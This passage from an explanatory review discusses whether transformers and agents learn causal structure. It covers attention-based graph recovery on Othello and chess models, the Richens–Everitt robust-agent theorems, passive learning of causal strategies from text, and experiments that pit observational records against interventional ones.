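Two steps in the derivation also look weak. First, to get C from the attention weights alone, Rohekar and colleagues assume that the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated with equal variance, and they cite the central limit theorem. That theorem is about sums tending towards a normal distribution, and it gives no reason to expect related words to have uncorrelated vectors. Second, attention weights on permitted tokens are always positive, so every pair of tokens in a GPT model has a positive covariance. When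 the method classes two tokens as independent without conditioning on anything, their covariance is therefore small but not zero.

Rohekar and colleagues (2023) prove that the recovered equivalence class contains the true graph of a sequence, assuming that a structural causal model generated every training sequence, that each token's final representation identifies it uniquely, and that faithfulness holds. The causal interpretation depends on these assumptions because, as they acknowledge, attention captures associations, which support only "rung-1 inference", meaning inference from observation.

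### Othello and chess

Rohekar and colleagues tested the GPT version on two networks that other researchers had trained to predict moves, one on about 132,000 real Othello games and the other on about 2.9 million chess games. Neither network received the rules or a picture of the board. The test games consisted of random legal moves, which are quite unlike the play of people trying to win. After 15 random moves, the Othello network proposed a legal next move 88% of the time, compared with an average of 95% over all lengths.

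In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In one game that Rohekar and colleagues show, Black's second move was possible only because Black's first had flipped a particular disc, and White's second move depended on both players' first moves. The recovered graph has exactly these arrows. This is encouraging, but it is one game, and they did not report how often the graphs match the real dependencies between moves.

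Their main measurement is a confidence score for each graph:

confidence = entropy of the p-values above 0.01 − entropy of the p-values below it

Entropy measures how spread out the values are. If two tokens are independent, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while a clear dependence pushes it towards 0. A high score therefore means the tests clearly separate dependent pairs from independent ones.

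At every Othello sequence length the researchers tested, from 15 to 30 moves, the average score was higher when the network then proposed a legal move. The difference was statistically significant from 15 to 22 moves. When the score used only correlations between pairs of moves, without conditioning on other moves, the difference was significant only at 20. In both games, legal moves became more common as the score rose. When the researchers switched off attention heads, the Othello network kept more of its accuracy if they started with the low-scoring heads rather than the high-scoring ones.

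The pattern of conditional correlations in attention gives some evidence about when these networks will follow the rules, but not about causal direction, which the order of the moves fixed beforehand. The score doesn't measure whether a graph is correct, since clean test results can produce a wrong graph. An unusual position could also be a common cause that blurs the attention pattern and makes an illegal move more likely, without the graph having any effect on the move. Switching off heads is an intervention and rules out some of these explanations, but it shows that the high-scoring heads matter, not that the network uses the graph computed from them. A more direct test would change an early move and check whether the network's predictions change for the moves that the graph connects to it, and for no others.

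An earlier Othello experiment gives better evidence of a model of the game. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes how researchers found a representation of the board in such a network's activations and edited it. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when that board was outside the training data. Here the network computes in the same direction as the causes in the game, since the position of the discs determines which moves are legal.

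### What robust agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt show when an agent must have learned the direction of causes in the world. They define an agent as anything that makes a decision to maximise a payoff, which includes a network that makes predictions. An agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to 1 or flipping it. A mixture applies one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Suppose an agent is told which mixture is in force and has zero regret under all of them. Then, for almost all environments that meet two conditions, one can work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff from the agent's choices alone.

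The rain example shows how the proof works. An agent bets each morning on whether the ground is wet, without looking, and wins 1 if it is right. We know the variables and the payoff but not the arrows. We tell the agent that we will make it rain with probability q and otherwise keep the ground dry. If the world has the arrow rain → wet, the ground is wet with probability 0.9q, so the agent should switch its bet from "dry" to "wet" when

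0.9 × q = 0.5, or q ≈ 0.56

From where it switches, we can therefore infer that P(wet) under do(Rain = 1) is 0.5/0.56, or about 0.9. Similar bets give 0.1 under do(Rain = 0). The two numbers differ, so rain affects wetness. If the arrow ran from wet to rain, both would be 0.26. Bets on undisturbed mornings show that the ground is wet 26% of the time, so given the two probabilities above, the probability of rain must be 0.2.

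In larger graphs, the proof starts with variables that affect the payoff directly and works back through their causes. At each step it combines interventions until only one probability is unknown, finds the point where the agent's decision switches, and solves for that probability.

A second theorem allows some regret. If the betting agent may fall short by 0.05, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.53 and q = 0.58, and we learn only that the probability lies between about 0.86 and 0.95. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and the recovered graph can miss weak arrows. A third theorem gives the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts.

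The two conditions are that the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves and that the decision must not affect the variables that determine the payoff. The second condition holds for betting on the weather but not for a robot that moves things around. The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never its average. The set of variables must also include all their common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.

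In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the second condition, so their version covers agents that act on their environment. Another extension replaces interventions with goals. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), *General agents contain world models* (2025) mainly shows that an agent with bounded regret on a rich enough set of multi-step goals, in one fixed environment, must have learned an approximate transition model. Such a model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, but it need not represent which of two variables in the same state causes the other, so it is weaker evidence that the agent has learned causal direction.

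The word "learned" can mislead in all of these results. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the theorem concerns only behaviour. Someone who can question the agent under every intervention can reconstruct a causal model from its answers, but the agent may not contain a separate part that represents or consults that model. A large enough lookup table of bets would satisfy the theorem. The post also finds it unnatural that the agent receives the intervention as an input, since real agents must work out from their senses what has changed. In their paper, Richens and Everitt reply to a version of this point by arguing that coping with a known change is no harder than coping with an unknown one, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one.

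Neither theorem implies that training will produce such an agent. A network trained only on records of undisturbed mornings can predict perfectly and still give either answer to the hose question, 0.20 or 0.69, because both fit its data. Richens and Everitt make the same point with a classifier. Even unlimited examples of features and labels don't guarantee that it will adapt to interventions on either one, unless something else, such as an assumption of additive noise, identifies which causes which. Unlabelled examples from the changed environment may also be enough, because an intervention on the cause shifts the distribution of the effect.

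### Learning from other people's experiments

A language model only reads, but it may still learn about causes, because text can report the results of experiments. As Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) takes roughly the opposite view, arguing that training on fixed collections of text captures correlations rather than the results of interventions. This argument treats passive data and observational data as the same thing.

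One experiment used five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what happened, then acted to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A transformer learned only by imitating records of the expert. In these records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the transformer had to discover this through its own interventions.

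The network earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations. When a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

The transformer had learned a procedure for finding the direction of causation, and this procedure requires access to the system at test time. It could not have inferred from passive data that D causes E. Follow-up experiments confirmed that observing without intervening was not enough.

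Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined a reward by changing objects and seeing what happened. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of the properties. It still succeeded when the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The tasks were small, and the researchers caution that confounding remains a problem for passive learners and that active training is often better.

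Text can also state directly which variable causes which. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that scientific writing contains many statements about interventions, for example that clamping one variable removes a spurious correlation between two others. A language model can reproduce these claims, which are reliable to the extent that the writers understood the system. Reproducing such claims would explain a correct answer about hoses and rain, but it wouldn't help with a system that nobody has described.

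Records of actions can also mislead. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), ordinary prediction from logged actions gives the right effects if the model sees the full state and has enough varied data, and if nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. But if a gardener hoses the ground mainly on nights with a dry forecast, and the log leaves out the forecast, hosing will appear to prevent rain.

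Even a model trained on interventions may not use them when it has observations to hand. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers on simulated systems in which X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes the two negatively correlated. Every network had to predict the effect of setting X, and they differed in the records supplied with the question. In 50 test systems, the predicted effects were:

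| Records supplied | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because X raised Y in every training and test system, so a network could score well by always predicting a positive effect. Xun found that the networks trained on interventions had learned to do this. On problems adapted from CLadder, a benchmark of textbook causal questions, about 96% of their predictions were positive even when the true effect was negative.

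Xun therefore retrained them on systems where the effect was equally likely to be positive or negative. The network given only interventions now had to infer the direction from the records, and on new systems of the same kind it predicted 74% of the true effect on average. The network that was also given observations predicted almost no effect. On the CLadder problems, both were still biased towards positive answers.

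The reversals in the mixed case occurred because the observations in the prompt overrode interventional evidence that the network could otherwise use. When Xun deleted the observations from the prompts of the original mixed network, the network got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems. Patching the early layers restored nearly all of the lost effect. The patch replaced the activations at the positions of the observational records with activations from a run in which those records were blank.

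Larger models face the same limit when they have only observations. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves that fine-tuning, preference training and examples in the prompt produce predictors that can't distinguish causal graphs that generate similar observational data. CausaLab, a test environment described in *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, creates a new causal model for each episode, so a language model can't rely on facts it has read. With observations of six variables, GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, solved 92% of the tasks at its high reasoning setting, but its graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47. Agents that chose their own interventions recovered the causal structure far more accurately.
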